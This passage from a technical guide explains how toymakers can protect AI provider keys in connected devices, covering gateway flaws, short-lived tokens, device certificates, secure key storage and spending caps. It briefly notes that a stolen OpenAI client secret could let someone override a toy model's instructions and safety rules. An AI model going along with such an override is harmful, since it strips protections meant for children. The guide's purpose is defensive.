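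Operators can fix this without an upgrade by setting a long random key. The number who have done so is unknown. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 gateways, but most appeared to be test systems or decoys set up to attract attackers, so the two scans aren't comparable.

LiteLLM's security policy does not count setup mistakes, such as a missing master key, as vulnerabilities. This is reasonable up to a point, since no software can force its operator to choose a good password. But until version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key treated every caller as an administrator, when it could have refused to start.

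Other faults affected operators who had set a proper key. Shriki describes one that made the part of LiteLLM that connects AI models to outside tools accept invalid credentials. LiteLLM has released a fix, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw among those known to have been exploited by attackers.

In October the security company Check Point disclosed two more vulnerabilities in LiteLLM. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that they could let anyone with an account on the gateway take it over, and that one could expose the provider keys. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9. Check Point also advises operators to remove unused accounts, test whether restricted accounts are restricted in practice, and replace the provider keys if there is any sign of an intrusion before the update.

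Allowing anyone with an account to use the gateway is riskier for a toymaker than for an office, which gives accounts to its staff. If a toymaker connected its bears directly to the gateway and gave each one an account, any buyer who extracted a bear's credential could use that account. A safer design keeps the gateway on a private network, behind a small server that accepts only the few kinds of request a bear needs to make.

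Prompt updates fix known flaws, but an update can itself be malicious. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains how an intruder published a compromised version on 21 October. In May, someone at the company had accidentally put a master key for an internal tool in a public code repository. The company noticed quickly, removed the key from view and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The intruder used it 136 days later and obtained an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization. On the company's other internal systems, the intruder looked mainly for keys to AI providers.

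LiteLLM blocked the compromised Python package about an hour and 45 minutes after publication and removed the other copies within three hours. It removed almost everyone's access to its code and began revoking every credential it had, even without evidence of theft. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes two earlier malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole cloud credentials and keys. An operator who had upgraded to fix the unsafe default in older versions could have installed one of them.

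Waiting a day before installing a routine update would have avoided the October release, but waiting is dangerous when attackers are already exploiting the flaw the update fixes. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by running less software. A bear that uses one model from one provider doesn't need a gateway to a hundred, and a small relay is easier to check. Writing its own relay doesn't guarantee safety, though, since many developers in the iPhone study left theirs open.

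### Short-lived tokens

A relay for live conversation has to carry all the audio in both directions, while with short-lived tokens the manufacturer's server only has to help start each conversation.

Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes an exchange for Gemini much like the one for OpenAI's temporary keys. By default, the token can open only one session, and the toy has one minute to open it and 30 minutes to send messages. The manufacturer's server can also lock the token to a particular model and settings, so the toy's instructions stay on the server. If the manufacturer doesn't lock the token, whoever holds it can make more of these choices.

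The tokens work only with Google's Live API, which handles live conversations. A gadget that identifies a plant by sending a single photograph to the ordinary Gemini API would still need a relay.

OpenAI offers temporary keys, called client secrets, for its Realtime API, an interface for live voice. The manufacturer chooses how long each one lasts, from ten seconds to two hours according to Navai, a software library that uses client secrets. According to OpenAI's *Create client secret*, one secret can open several sessions until it expires, and a session may continue after that.

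OpenAI also lets the server attach settings to a client secret, including the model's instructions. These settings are weaker than Google's locked ones because they "can also be overridden by the client connection". This still applied in August 2026, and OpenAI's main reference uses the same wording. Someone who takes a client secret from a bear may therefore be able to drop the bear's personality and safety rules and use the model for something else.

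OpenAI's newer voice service, GPT-Live, does not give the client a token. The developer's server opens each session and adds the model and instructions. OpenAI offers the same approach for the Realtime API and recommends it for simpler setup and faster connections. The client still has a channel that can carry changes to the session, so a manufacturer should test whether someone could use it to replace the instructions.

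A server that opens GPT-Live sessions for anyone who asks can be expensive even if nobody speaks. OpenAI charges for 15 seconds of voice when the server creates a session this way, and credits the amount once the conversation starts. If a stranger requested 1,000 sessions and abandoned them, the manufacturer might have to pay for more than four hours of voice.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, documents both methods. In *Use the GPT Realtime API via WebRTC*, it describes having the server negotiate the session as more secure, because the client never sees the token. (WebRTC is a standard for sending live sound and video.) Microsoft also provides a filter that keeps messages containing the model's instructions from reaching the client. In the basic example, however, the client's code requests the filter, so a device owner who could change that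 code might be able to remove the request.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also offers short-lived tokens for its voice service. A June 2026 copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes shows that a token's lifetime is configurable and gives five minutes as an example. xAI doesn't let the server attach session settings to a token.

### What a copied token is worth

Suppose the manufacturer's server gets a token for a toy bear at 16:00:00, and the bear uses it to start a conversation two seconds later. The table compares a Gemini token that has the default settings with an OpenAI client secret that the manufacturer has set to last five minutes.

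| When someone copies the token | Gemini token | OpenAI client secret |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00:01, before the bear connects | One session until 16:30, if the thief connects before the bear does | Several sessions, if the thief opens them before 16:05 |
| 16:00:30, during the conversation | No new session, because the bear has used the token | Several sessions, if the thief opens them before 16:05 |
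| 16:04:50 | No new session | Ten seconds to open sessions, which may then continue after 16:05 |
| 16:06 | No new session | No new session |

A provider key copied at any of these times would work until someone revoked it.

If a thief used the Gemini token first, the bear's attempt to connect would fail and it would have to ask for another token, which the manufacturer might notice. Once the bear has connected, its Gemini session has to reconnect every ten minutes, and Google lets it use the same token. A thief with the token might be able to take over the conversation this way, but would probably also need to know which session to resume.

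Outsiders can't easily copy the token, because TLS encrypts it on the way to the bear. The more likely problem is an owner who has extracted the bear's long-term credential and can use it to get new tokens from the manufacturer's server on request.

The server therefore has to limit how many tokens each bear can get. With the default settings, eight Gemini tokens a day would allow at most four hours of conversation. The same limit wouldn't work as well with OpenAI's client secrets, since each can open several sessions. If the server opens the sessions itself, it can count them.

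### Choosing between a relay and a token

A direct connection should make conversation faster because the sound doesn't have to pass through another server. Google lists this as an advantage of its tokens but gives no figure. The difference may be small if the relay is in the same region as the provider's data centre, but larger if a bear in Australia has to go through a relay in Europe. The bear does have to get a token before it can start talking. By default, a Gemini token must be used to open a session within a minute, so the bear can't get one long in advance.

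Relaying the audio costs little. OpenAI's example settings use uncompressed audio at 24,000 samples a second. At two bytes per sample, ten minutes take up 28.8 megabytes. If 50,000 bears each sent and received a combined ten minutes of audio a day, the relay would pass on 1.44 terabytes daily. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, this would cost $72 a day, or about 53 cents per bear per year. Compression would reduce the cost. A small company would probably spend much more on staff to keep the relay running day and night, though a server that only issues tokens also needs some of that upkeep.

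A relay gives the manufacturer more control than tokens do. With a relay, the manufacturer can stop a conversation halfway through or check a reply before the child hears it. With tokens, it can refuse to issue new ones, but an open session may continue for some time. The manufacturer may also know less about what happened in the session. TrueFoundry, which sells gateway software, warns that its gateway doesn't record live audio sent directly to OpenAI the way it records audio that passes through it.

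A relay also makes it easier to switch providers or adapt to a provider's changes. Microsoft has retired the preview version of its voice interface and tells customers to move to new addresses. A manufacturer with a relay could make that change on its server. Toys that connect directly might need new firmware, unless the manufacturer had designed its server to send them the address with each token.

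The best argument for direct connections is privacy, which the commenter rvnx raised when IKKO moved its earbuds to a relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that a relay holds the full text of each request and reply while handling them. For families who trust OpenAI or Google more than an unfamiliar toy company, a direct connection removes one party that could read or lose what their child said.

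But the manufacturer may still be listening even when the connection is direct. The toy could send it a second copy of the conversation, which a technically skilled owner might detect in the toy's network traffic. The manufacturer could also listen from its own server, which the owner couldn't detect that way. Microsoft documents how a developer's server can join a session to record or control it when that server negotiates the session, which is the option Microsoft recommends as more secure. This option keeps the token away from the owner, but it can also give the manufacturer a way to hear the conversation.

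The provider receives the conversation in either design. With a direct connection, it also sees the household's internet address, which a relay can hide. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running relays inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor meant to stop even the relay's operator from reading the traffic.

A direct connection offers some extra privacy if the manufacturer doesn't record the session, but owners have to take the manufacturer's word for that, just as they do when it promises not to store conversations sent through a relay. The ability to check replies probably matters more than the extra privacy in a young child's toy, but a direct connection is easier to justify for earbuds that translate an adult's private conversations.

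### Letting owners supply their own keys

A third option is for the owner to open an account with the provider and enter their own API key in the companion app. Some iPhone apps work this way, although Gao and colleagues left them out of their study. The manufacturer then has no provider key that could leak and doesn't pay for the AI service, and an owner who takes the device apart finds only their own key.

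This suits hobbyists and people who already pay for an AI account. It is a poor fit for a toy sold in a shop, because a parent would have to set up billing with a company they may never have dealt with and work out what the toy costs to run. The device might also not need an account with the manufacturer, which some owners would prefer.

The key is still a bearer credential, and the owner pays if someone steals it. A thief could copy the key from the device's memory, and so could a buyer if the owner sold the device without erasing it. The companion app might also send the key to the manufacturer's server. If that server held thousands of customers' keys, a break-in could leave all of those customers with bills.

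Owners can limit the damage by creating a separate key for the device, with as few permissions as possible and a low spending limit if the provider offers one. They can then revoke it without affecting anything else they use. The manufacturer can help by storing the key only on the device and providing a factory reset that erases it, but the manufacturer can't replace owners' keys. When Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys in June 2026, a manufacturer with a relay could make the change once, while owners who had supplied such keys would each have had to fix their own.

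### Knowing which device is asking

With either a relay or short-lived tokens, the manufacturer's server still has to decide whose requests to accept. Google tells developers that its tokens "will only be as secure as your backend authentication method".

 

OpenAI gives a similar warning about its example server, which checks only which web page a request came from. Developers have to add their own authentication, authorization and request limits before opening the server to the public.

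The user of a plush bear can't log in as a website visitor would, because the bear has no keyboard and the user may be four years old. Neither a serial number nor a shared password is enough. The server needs to identify each bear by something that can't be copied to a laptop.

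## How can a server tell a genuine device from an imitation?

A server can recognise a genuine device by checking that it holds a private key that no other device has. Some products instead send a serial number or similar identifier, which anyone can copy.

### Why a serial number isn't proof

A manufacturer can use a bear's serial number to look up its warranty, count its questions or block it. But a serial number sent with a request only indicates which bear the request is supposed to come from, and isn't evidence that it came from that bear.

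Many identifiers are also easy to guess. If a manufacturer numbers its bears in order, the owner of bear 20417 can assume that there is a bear 20418. The first eight of an IMEI's 15 digits identify the model, the next six identify the unit, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Each model code therefore has only a million possible IMEIs. If a manufacturer has sold 50,000 devices under one code, a random guess within that code has a one in 20 chance of matching a real device. The IMEI check that IKKO reportedly added to its relay is weak for this reason, unless the relay checks something else too.

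Giving each bear a long random password would prevent guessing, but the password would still be a bearer credential, so anyone who copied it could use it.

### A signed challenge

In a better method, the chip in each bear generates its own key pair at the factory and sends out only the public key. The manufacturer's certificate authority then signs a certificate linking that public key to bear 20417. The bear stores both the certificate and the private key, but only the private key is secret.

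When the bear connects, the server sends it a challenge, as in the table below. Here *k* is the bear's private key, *P* is its public key and *N* is a random number.

| Step | Sender | Message or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bear | Certificate linking bear 20417 to *P* |
| 2 | Server | *N* |
| 3 | Bear | *S* = sign(*k*, *N* and the server's name) |
| 4 | None | The server checks the certificate, then checks *S* using *P*, *N* and its own name |

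Someone who records this exchange gets the certificate, *N* and *S*, but not *k*, so they can't answer the next challenge. The bear also signs the server's name, because otherwise a fake server could pass on a challenge from the real one and forward the bear's answer.

A recording becomes useful if the server repeats its challenges. Suppose *N* had only 65,536 possible values. A bear that connected 20 times a day would answer 7,300 challenges in a year, and someone who had recorded all the exchanges could then answer about one new challenge in ten. If *N* is a 128-bit random number, repeats are so unlikely that a manufacturer can ignore them.

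Manufacturers rarely need to write this exchange themselves, because TLS includes it as an option called mutual TLS. The bear and the server both present certificates, and the bear signs a fingerprint of the messages exchanged so far. Those messages include fresh random values, so the signature is valid only for that connection.

A device never sends its private key to the AWS IoT Core credential provider and only uses it to set up the mutual TLS connection, according to the accepted answer to a question on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post. The question's title, *AWS IoT Core credential provider requires private key to be sent*, contains an understandable mistake, since the user had seen a command that takes the private key as an input.

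Public keys also make a break-in at the server less damaging. A thief who steals a list of passwords may be able to impersonate every bear on it, but a list of public keys doesn't let anyone sign a challenge.

### Issuing the certificate

Some manufacturers can't give every device its own certificate at the factory. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists cost and technical limitations among the reasons. Its *Provisioning devices that don't have device certificates using fleet provisioning* describes two ways to issue certificates when devices first connect.

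In provisioning by claim, every unit of a product leaves the factory with the same "claim" certificate and private key. Each unit uses them once to obtain its own permanent certificate, then reconnects with the new one.

This puts a hard-coded credential back into every toy, but one much less powerful than a provider key. In AWS's example, the claim certificate can only enrol devices. A buyer who extracted it might still be able to enrol an imitation bear, so AWS advises manufacturers to watch for misuse and turn off a claim certificate if they find any. Turning it off would also stop genuine bears still in shops from enrolling. A manufacturer could limit this by using a different claim certificate for each production batch.

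The manufacturer can also run its own check before each enrolment, for instance by looking up the device's ID in a database, as AWS suggests. An impostor may be able to guess a valid ID if it is an ordinary serial number, so a long random code that works for only one enrolment would be safer.

If the toy has a companion app, the manufacturer doesn't need a shared credential. The parent logs in to the app, which obtains a temporary claim certificate and passes it to the bear along with the Wi-Fi password. The bear then has five minutes to exchange the temporary certificate for a permanent one. AWS's *Device provisioning* presents the shared certificate as an option for products whose owners can't use an app this way.

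Enrolment through an app shows that someone with an account added a device, but not that the device is a toy bear. A parent with the right skills could enrol a laptop instead. The manufacturer can limit the harm by restricting how many devices each account can add.

With either method, AWS can generate the permanent private key and send it to the bear, or the bear can generate the key and request only a certificate from AWS. The second option is safer because no copy of the key exists outside the bear. It requires a chip with a good source of random numbers, since two bears that generated the same key could impersonate each other.

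### From a certificate to an AI request

An AI provider won't normally accept a certificate from a toymaker's bear, so the manufacturer has to exchange it for a credential the provider accepts. AWS documents a service for this exchange, called a credential provider.

Suppose bear 20417 already has its certificate, and the manufacturer uses a model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. When a child wakes the bear, it connects to the credential provider by mutual TLS and requests temporary credentials. AWS checks that the certificate is valid and that the bear has permission to request them, then sends back an access key ID, a secret key and a session token. These last an hour by default, but the manufacturer can choose any period from 15 minutes to 12 hours.

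The bear uses the secret key to sign its request to Bedrock. AWS checks the signature and the manufacturer's access policy before the model answers. AWS's guide says the credentials can sign "any AWS request", though it doesn't mention Bedrock. If the manufacturer preferred a model from OpenAI or Google, the bear could send the signed request to a relay on AWS, which would add the provider key.

The bear's firmware refers to its permissions by a short name, called a role alias, so the manufacturer can change the permissions without updating any toys. Access policies can also refer to a device's name or certificate, so a manufacturer could prevent one bear from opening another's stored conversations.

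Someone who records a request to Bedrock doesn't learn the secret key, because the bear signs the request with it and never sends it. But the key isn't stored in protected hardware, so an owner who can read the bear's memory can copy all three credential values to a laptop and use them until they expire. If the manufacturer blocks the bear's certificate, the bear can't get new credentials, but the old ones may keep working for the rest of the hour.

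AWS's access policies also control which services a bear can call, but they don't limit how many requests it can make. A manufacturer that wants a daily limit needs to count requests itself, most easily on a relay.

### Tokens that work only with the right key

Someone who copies a sender-constrained token can't use it without the device's private key. The DPoP standard, RFC 9449, enforces this by requiring a new signed proof with every request. Fett and colleagues designed it partly for use where mutual TLS is awkward, such as in web browsers. They also consider apps on a user's own device good candidates, because these devices often have protected key storage. A toymaker could therefore use DPoP in its companion app.

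Someone who recorded both a token and a proof could repeat the request until the proof expired. Fett and colleagues say servers should accept a proof for only a brief period, preferably seconds or minutes. A server can also store each proof's unique identifier and reject any proof that reuses one, though this is harder when several machines answer at the same address and don't share their records.

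The proof covers the request's address and method, but not its contents. If someone could alter a request on its way to the server, they could replace the child's question with their own and the proof would still be valid. TLS normally prevents this, which is why the standard requires it.

The device's owner is harder to guard against. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a work computer, gives them future timestamps, and copies them to another machine to use later. A bear's owner who controlled its software could do the same for as long as the current token lasted. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable number that it has recently issued. Otherwise it can't tell whether the sender has the key or only a proof made earlier.

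DPoP doesn't show that a bear is genuine, because anyone can generate a key pair, so the manufacturer's server still has to check the bear's certificate before it issues a token. The server also can't add DPoP to the short-lived tokens that OpenAI and Google issue for voice sessions, which are bearer credentials. For now, the manufacturer can use DPoP mainly to protect requests to its own servers.

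### Where to keep the private key

A private key in ordinary flash memory is as easy to copy as a provider key, but much less valuable. If each bear is limited to 200 questions a day, an attacker would need the keys of 2,500 bears to match the attack that Sugue described, and buying those bears at $70 each would cost $175,000. Giving each bear its own key, even in ordinary flash, is therefore a large improvement on a shared provider key.

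Espressif's ESP32 family of inexpensive Wi-Fi chips has features that make copying harder. Flash encryption scrambles the software and data in the device's memory, and secure boot makes the chip run only software that the manufacturer has signed. *Your ESP32 product ships with the doors unlocked*, a guide by the software consultancy SEP, explains that a manufacturer needs both, because someone can still read the keys in memory if the device has only secure boot, and the device will still start modified software if it has only encryption.

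Espressif's *Security Overview* recommends a different flash encryption key for each device, so that breaking the encryption on one doesn't break it on the others. It also calls for the "release" mode of encryption in finished products. The development settings, which are more convenient for prototypes, can leave ways to bypass the protection.

Some of the family's chips, including the ESP32-P4 and, according to Espressif, the ESP32-S2, also have signing hardware. The bear's memory holds an encrypted copy of the private key, which only that hardware can decrypt. The software receives the signature but never the key, so it can't leak the key even if it has a serious fault.

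Larger processors, such as those in phones, often have a trusted execution environment (TEE), which protects keys even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. A secure element gives keys more protection by keeping them off the main processor.

| Where the key is | Who could copy it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flash | Anyone who can read the memory chip or run their own software on the device |
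| Encrypted flash with secure boot | Someone who finds a fault in the signed software or defeats the chip's protections |
| TEE | Someone who breaks the isolation, for example by measuring the processor's behaviour as it uses the key |
| Secure element | Someone with the skill and equipment to attack a chip designed to resist tampering |

Protected storage is most useful when an attacker breaks into many devices at once over the internet. If 50,000 bears keep their keys in ordinary flash, the attacker can copy all the keys and keep using them after the manufacturer repairs the software. If the keys can't leave the chips, the attacker can use them only until the repair cuts off access to the bears.

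### How many apps use protected hardware?

Most Android phones have a TEE, but many apps don't use it. In *KeyDroid*, Blessing, Anderson and Beresford collected 490,119 free apps with at least 10,000 downloads each and unpacked 486,234 of them. Among the 159,241 apps whose developers reported collecting sensitive data, 56% contained no reference to Android's system for keeping keys in trusted hardware, and only 5% referred to a secure element.

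The other 44% is an upper limit on use, since an app can contain code that it never runs. Nearly 95% of the calls that set up keys came from libraries written by other developers, so many app makers may not know that their apps use the hardware. (The paper gives the same 5.03% before and after removing apps that decline to use the secure element, so the real share is probably slightly lower.)

The low figures may have explanations other than carelessness. An app that collects someone's name, for example, may have no key worth protecting. When the researchers emailed 10,000 developers whose apps collected sensitive data without using the hardware, only 42 replied. Eighteen said their apps stored no credentials or didn't need the extra security, 14 mentioned older code or compatibility with older phones, and only three were worried about speed. With so few replies, these numbers may not represent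 developers in general.

Speed can be a real problem, but only for some tasks. The table shows average times on Google's Pixel 8 phone.

| Task | Ordinary software | TEE | Secure element |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sign a message of about 10 kilobytes | Not reported | 0.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Encrypt one mebibyte (about a million bytes) | 0.02 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 15.43 seconds |
| Create a 2,048-bit RSA key pair | 0.21 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 9.22 seconds |

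(The paper's introduction says that the secure element takes about three seconds to encrypt a mebibyte, but the detailed results give 15.43.)

In mutual TLS, the secure element signs once when the connection opens, and the main processor encrypts the speech with temporary keys. Nobody is likely to notice a delay of 0.15 seconds at the start of a conversation, and the bear has to create its key pair only once. If the secure element had to encrypt the speech too, the child would wait another 15 seconds for an answer after sending a mebibyte, which is about 22 seconds of speech in the uncompressed format from OpenAI's example settings. A toy's chip would have different timings from a phone's, but the same division of work applies.

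### What attestation adds

A device's signature shows that it can use a particular key. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware or an operating system about the device, its software or its keys. Apple and Google offer three forms that a manufacturer can use in a companion app.

| System | What it gives evidence of | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Attest | The key belongs to the manufacturer's real app on a genuine Apple device | Whether someone has modified the phone's operating system |
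| Google Play Integrity | The app matches a version that Google Play distributes, and the phone passes Google's checks | Whether a person or a script is operating the app |
| Android key attestation | The key is in a TEE or secure element, and the phone started with approved or modified system software | Whether the running software has a fault that lets an attacker use the key |

With App Attest, the app creates a key on the phone, Apple certifies it, and the app can use it to sign later requests. With Play Integrity, the app gets a fresh verdict from Google and passes it to the manufacturer's server. The verdict can include a fingerprint of the request if the server requires one. Gao and colleagues found 136 iPhone apps whose servers accepted a copied token sent from another computer. App Attest could help with this weakness, but only if the server checks the attestation and links it to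 the request.

Few Android developers ask for key attestation. Blessing and colleagues estimate that apps request it for about 1% of the keys they create in trusted hardware. They also cite a January 2021 scan that found only five of 112,886 apps using it. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that key attestation has become more common.

Attestation of the companion app provides evidence about the phone, but not about a plush bear with its own Wi-Fi chip. The bear can't use Apple's or Google's attestation services, but a factory certificate and secure boot can provide some of the same evidence. If the bear runs only the manufacturer's software, and only that software can use the private key, a valid signature is good evidence that it came from a genuine bear running that software.

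### Misuse of a genuine device

Someone who takes over a device can usually make it sign requests, even if they can't copy its key. Blessing and colleagues call this a "fundamental limitation" of keeping keys in hardware. An owner could do this without opening the bear, by playing questions to it through a loudspeaker. The server would receive valid signatures from a genuine bear running the official software. So limits on each bear's use are still necessary, however good its hardware is.

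Someone can also steal keys at the factory, before anyone buys a bear. If the factory generates the private keys on a computer and copies them into the bears, a dishonest employee or an intruder can keep a copy. If the factory holds the certificate authority's signing key, a thief who takes it could create valid certificates for bears the factory never made.

The manufacturer can avoid the first problem by having each chip generate its own key, and the second by keeping the signing key away from the factory. It should also compare the number of certificates requested with the number of bears it ordered. If it ordered 50,000 bears and the factory requests 52,000 certificates, the extra 2,000 might be for replacements for faulty bears, or for bears the factory plans to sell for its own profit. A server that accepts only the certificates of bears on the manufacturer's delivery list would reject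 the extras.

### Locking owners out

Secure boot and attestation can also prevent people from changing devices they own. Espressif's *Security* gives "Preventing untrustworthy code from being executed" as its first goal. On a bear with secure boot, the manufacturer decides which code is trustworthy. Secure boot blocks a thief, but it also blocks an owner who wants to repair the bear's software or run it without the manufacturer's servers, as Goldman did with an air purifier. If the manufacturer goes out of business and nobody else has its signing key, the bear may permanently lose its ability to talk.

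A phone may fail Google's attestation checks if its owner has replaced the Android system, even if the replacement has newer security fixes.

Manufacturers can reply that they pay for the AI service, so they are entitled to refuse requests from software they don't recognise. Secure boot also protects people other than the owner. Without it, someone could install listening software on a toy bear and sell it second-hand to a family.

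These are good reasons to control access to the AI service, but they don't justify locking the bear permanently. A manufacturer could let anyone with physical access to the bear install other software, as long as the bear first erased its factory key. The owner would lose the manufacturer's AI service but could connect the bear to their own account with a provider. An altered bear would no longer work with the official app, which would warn a family that bought one. Google's Pixel phones offer a similar choice. Unlocking one erases the owner's data and changes what key attestation reports.

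Secure boot would take extra engineering, and the maker of a $70 toy has little commercial reason to pay for it. Without it, the manufacturer could still give each toy its own key and daily usage limit. The toys would have less protection against tampering, but someone who copied a key could use only that toy's daily allowance.

### Keys that have to last for years

A toy may stay in use for ten years, so its factory-installed key has to withstand a decade of advances in codebreaking. The statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet is a good reason to make device keys replaceable. However, it names no algorithms, doesn't mention device keys and describes no immediate threat to the public.

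Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it received a briefing, goes further and advises assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Most device certificates use one or the other. The US National Security Agency addressed its own warning to the operators and suppliers of national security systems, not to toymakers. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them, and this applies to toys as well.

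Hardware can make it difficult to switch a device to a post-quantum algorithm. The signing hardware that Espressif describes for the ESP32-S2 and ESP32-P4 produces RSA signatures, and a firmware update can't change that. If the bear has enough memory, it might be able to run a new algorithm in software and keep the new key in encrypted flash, but that key would have less protection than the old one.

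To make the change, the bear would generate a new key pair, identify itself with its old key and receive a new certificate. The manufacturer would have to finish the change before anyone could forge the old signatures, because after that an imitation bear could also request a new certificate. A bear that was offline throughout would miss the change, and its owner would have to enrol it again through the companion app.

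## How are leaks limited, found and repaired once devices are in homes?

How hard a leak is to repair depends mostly on where the leaked credential was stored. A manufacturer can replace a provider key on its relay in minutes, and owners may never notice. If the key is in firmware, revoking it cuts off every device that hasn't installed an update.

### Dividing up the account

A toymaker that sells a talking bear and dragon, and is testing an owl, should have at least three provider keys. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends separate keys for development, testing and production. Customers can then see where their usage comes from and disable one key without affecting the others.

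Separate keys don't always have separate limits. According to Google's *Billing* guide, a Gemini key has no billing settings of its own, and spending with any key in a project counts towards that project's cap. The toymaker therefore needs three projects, not just three keys. OpenAI also sets limits by project, while Anthropic divides accounts into workspaces. A workspace with no limit of its own can use the whole organization's allowance, so someone with a key leaked from the owl's test system could use up that allowance and stop the bear from responding.

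Because a relay has a few fixed internet addresses, the manufacturer can list them with OpenAI, which then rejects requests to its account from anywhere else, even with a valid key. A copied key would then work only from inside the manufacturer's own systems. OpenAI also supports workload identity federation, in which a trusted service, such as the relay's cloud platform, confirms the relay's identity and OpenAI issues the relay a short-lived token. The relay then has no long-lived OpenAI key that an employee could leak.

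An expiry date is sensible for a key on a relay, as is Anthropic's suggestion of replacing keys regularly, for example every 90 days. But if the key is in firmware, any toy that hasn't received an update with a new key by the expiry date will stop talking.

The toymaker has to set each bear's limits on the relay. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a similar system for companies whose developers use Claude. The gateway checks each developer's daily, weekly or monthly cap on every request, and refuses further requests once the developer has passed it. A toymaker could also add a cap for each household, so that someone can't get ten allowances by enrolling ten laptops as bears, though someone with ten real bears may deserve that many.

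### Which spending caps stop the spending?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer caps that stop requests, but some settings that look like caps only send a warning. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly limit blocks requests only if the customer also turns on an option to enforce it. The table compares OpenAI's and Google's controls with those in Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

| Provider | What stops requests | What may not | How quickly a cap acts |
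|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An enforced limit on a project or the whole organization | Spend alerts, and limits without enforcement | Not instantly; OpenAI gives no figure |
| Google | A cap on a project or billing account, or an empty prepaid balance | Billing alerts | Up to about ten minutes late for a project cap; long-running jobs can overspend further |
| Anthropic | A limit on a workspace or the whole organization | A limit on the default workspace, which can miss some kinds of use | Anthropic gives no figure |

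Google's ten-minute delay would cost only about $286 at $1,715 an hour, the average rate in the $82,314 Gemini theft. The customer pays for any overspending during the delay, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

The size of the cap matters much more. Suppose the toymaker normally spends $6,000 a month and enforces a monthly cap of $9,000. A thief who started on the first of the month at $1,715 an hour would exhaust it in a little over five hours. The toymaker would lose about $9,000 instead of more than $1 million, but its toys would be silent until it raised the cap or the month ended. If the key were on a relay, the toymaker could replace it and raise the cap the same afternoon, whereas with a key in firmware, a higher cap would mostly give the thief more to spend.

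Monthly limits are weakest at the start of the month, as someone pointed out in the OpenAI forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. Customers can now enforce OpenAI's project budgets, so complaints in the thread that these budgets only send alerts are out of date.

Google is moving Gemini customers to prepaid credit, which adds another limit. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working. Customers can have Google top up the balance automatically, but they should also set a monthly maximum for these payments so that a thief's spending doesn't keep triggering them.

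Rate limits can also help contain a leak. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* describes how customers can cap the requests and tokens (the units of text that models process) a project can use over a given time. Anthropic also restricts how fast an organization's use of a model can grow, so it may refuse some requests after a sudden jump. This could slow down a thief, but it could also disrupt a toymaker's service on Christmas morning, when many new toys are turned on at once.

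### Scanning the finished product

Many companies scan their source code for keys, but the scanners miss some and raise many false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) found that GitHub's scanner was the most precise of the tools tested. Three-quarters of its alerts were real, compared with only 6% of TruffleHog's, but it found at most 36% of the secrets.

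TruffleHog did much better in *IssueGuard* (2026), a study of secrets in bug reports. It found 94% of the secrets, and 55% of its alerts were correct. The two studies used different texts and probably different versions of the tool, so a manufacturer can't assume that either result applies to its own code.

Scanning source code also misses keys that the build system adds later, as it did in Hanwha's camera firmware. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web applications at one organization and found working credentials in 113 of them, although the organization scanned for secrets before release. Gorijala then tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from the finished applications. The best scanner that only read the files found 36.6%, and the best that also considered how the application ran found 77.8%. All nine missed 27 credentials (13.9%), which turned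 up only in a manual search.

Gorijala declares a conflict of interest as a tool developer, and the result comes from one organization's web applications, which may not be typical. Still, it supports scanning the software customers receive as well as its source code. Demir and colleagues recommend scanning both and stopping the release if either contains a credential.

Little public evidence shows how well scanners work on firmware. If an image is compressed or encrypted, a scanner that can't unpack it may find nothing. The manufacturer can avoid this by scanning the files before encrypting them.

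A manufacturer also knows its own keys, which outside researchers don't, so it can search for those exact strings and their common encodings with what should be almost no false alarms. This won't find a key that the software assembles while running, so the manufacturer should also check what a finished unit sends. A brand that buys finished firmware may not know which keys its supplier used, and would then have to rely on pattern scanning and traffic tests, or require the supplier to disclose the keys.

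### When a provider finds the key first

Some providers disable keys that appear in public. GitHub forwards any Anthropic key it finds in a public repository to Anthropic, which revokes the key and notifies the customer (GitHub, 2024). Google blocks Gemini keys it knows have leaked. In *API key is leaked*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that their program received the message "Your API key was reported as leaked. Please use another API key."

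These programmes have gaps. GitHub can't detect a key that someone extracts from a pair of earbuds and shares in a private chat. Many credentials in public code also keep working for years. The security company GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found nearly 70% still working in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). These were credentials of many kinds, so the figures don't measure how well the AI providers' own programmes work.

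GitGuardian blames the delay on companies' fear that changing a credential will interrupt their service. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, but its explanation is plausible. The fear is justified for a company with a provider key in its firmware.

### Spotting theft from usage

If 50,000 bears each ask ten questions a day, the provider receives 500,000 requests. A thief who sends another 5,000 increases the total by 1%, so the traffic looks like that of an ordinary busy day. If the thief sent those 5,000 requests through a relay with one bear's credential, they would be 500 times that bear's normal use.

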